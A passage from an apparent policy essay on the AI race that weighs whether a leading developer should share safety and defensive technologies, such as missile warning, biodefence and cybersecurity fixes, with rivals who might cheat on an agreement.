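However, the leader cannot take the knowledge back if the rival cheats. The rival could accept the technology, resume racing from a stronger position and leave the leader with less time to make its own systems safe. A company would also need its government's permission to share sensitive technology abroad. A winner with a decisive advantage could still destroy the laboratories and data centres where its rivals use that knowledge.

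The case for sharing technology in advance is strongest when it protects its owner without posing much threat to others. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions missile warning systems, defences against biological weapons and help with cybersecurity. A country that already had these would be harder to dominate, whatever the winner had promised. Some carry risks, since software that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But the leader could share finished software fixes and vaccines more freely than the systems that designed them.
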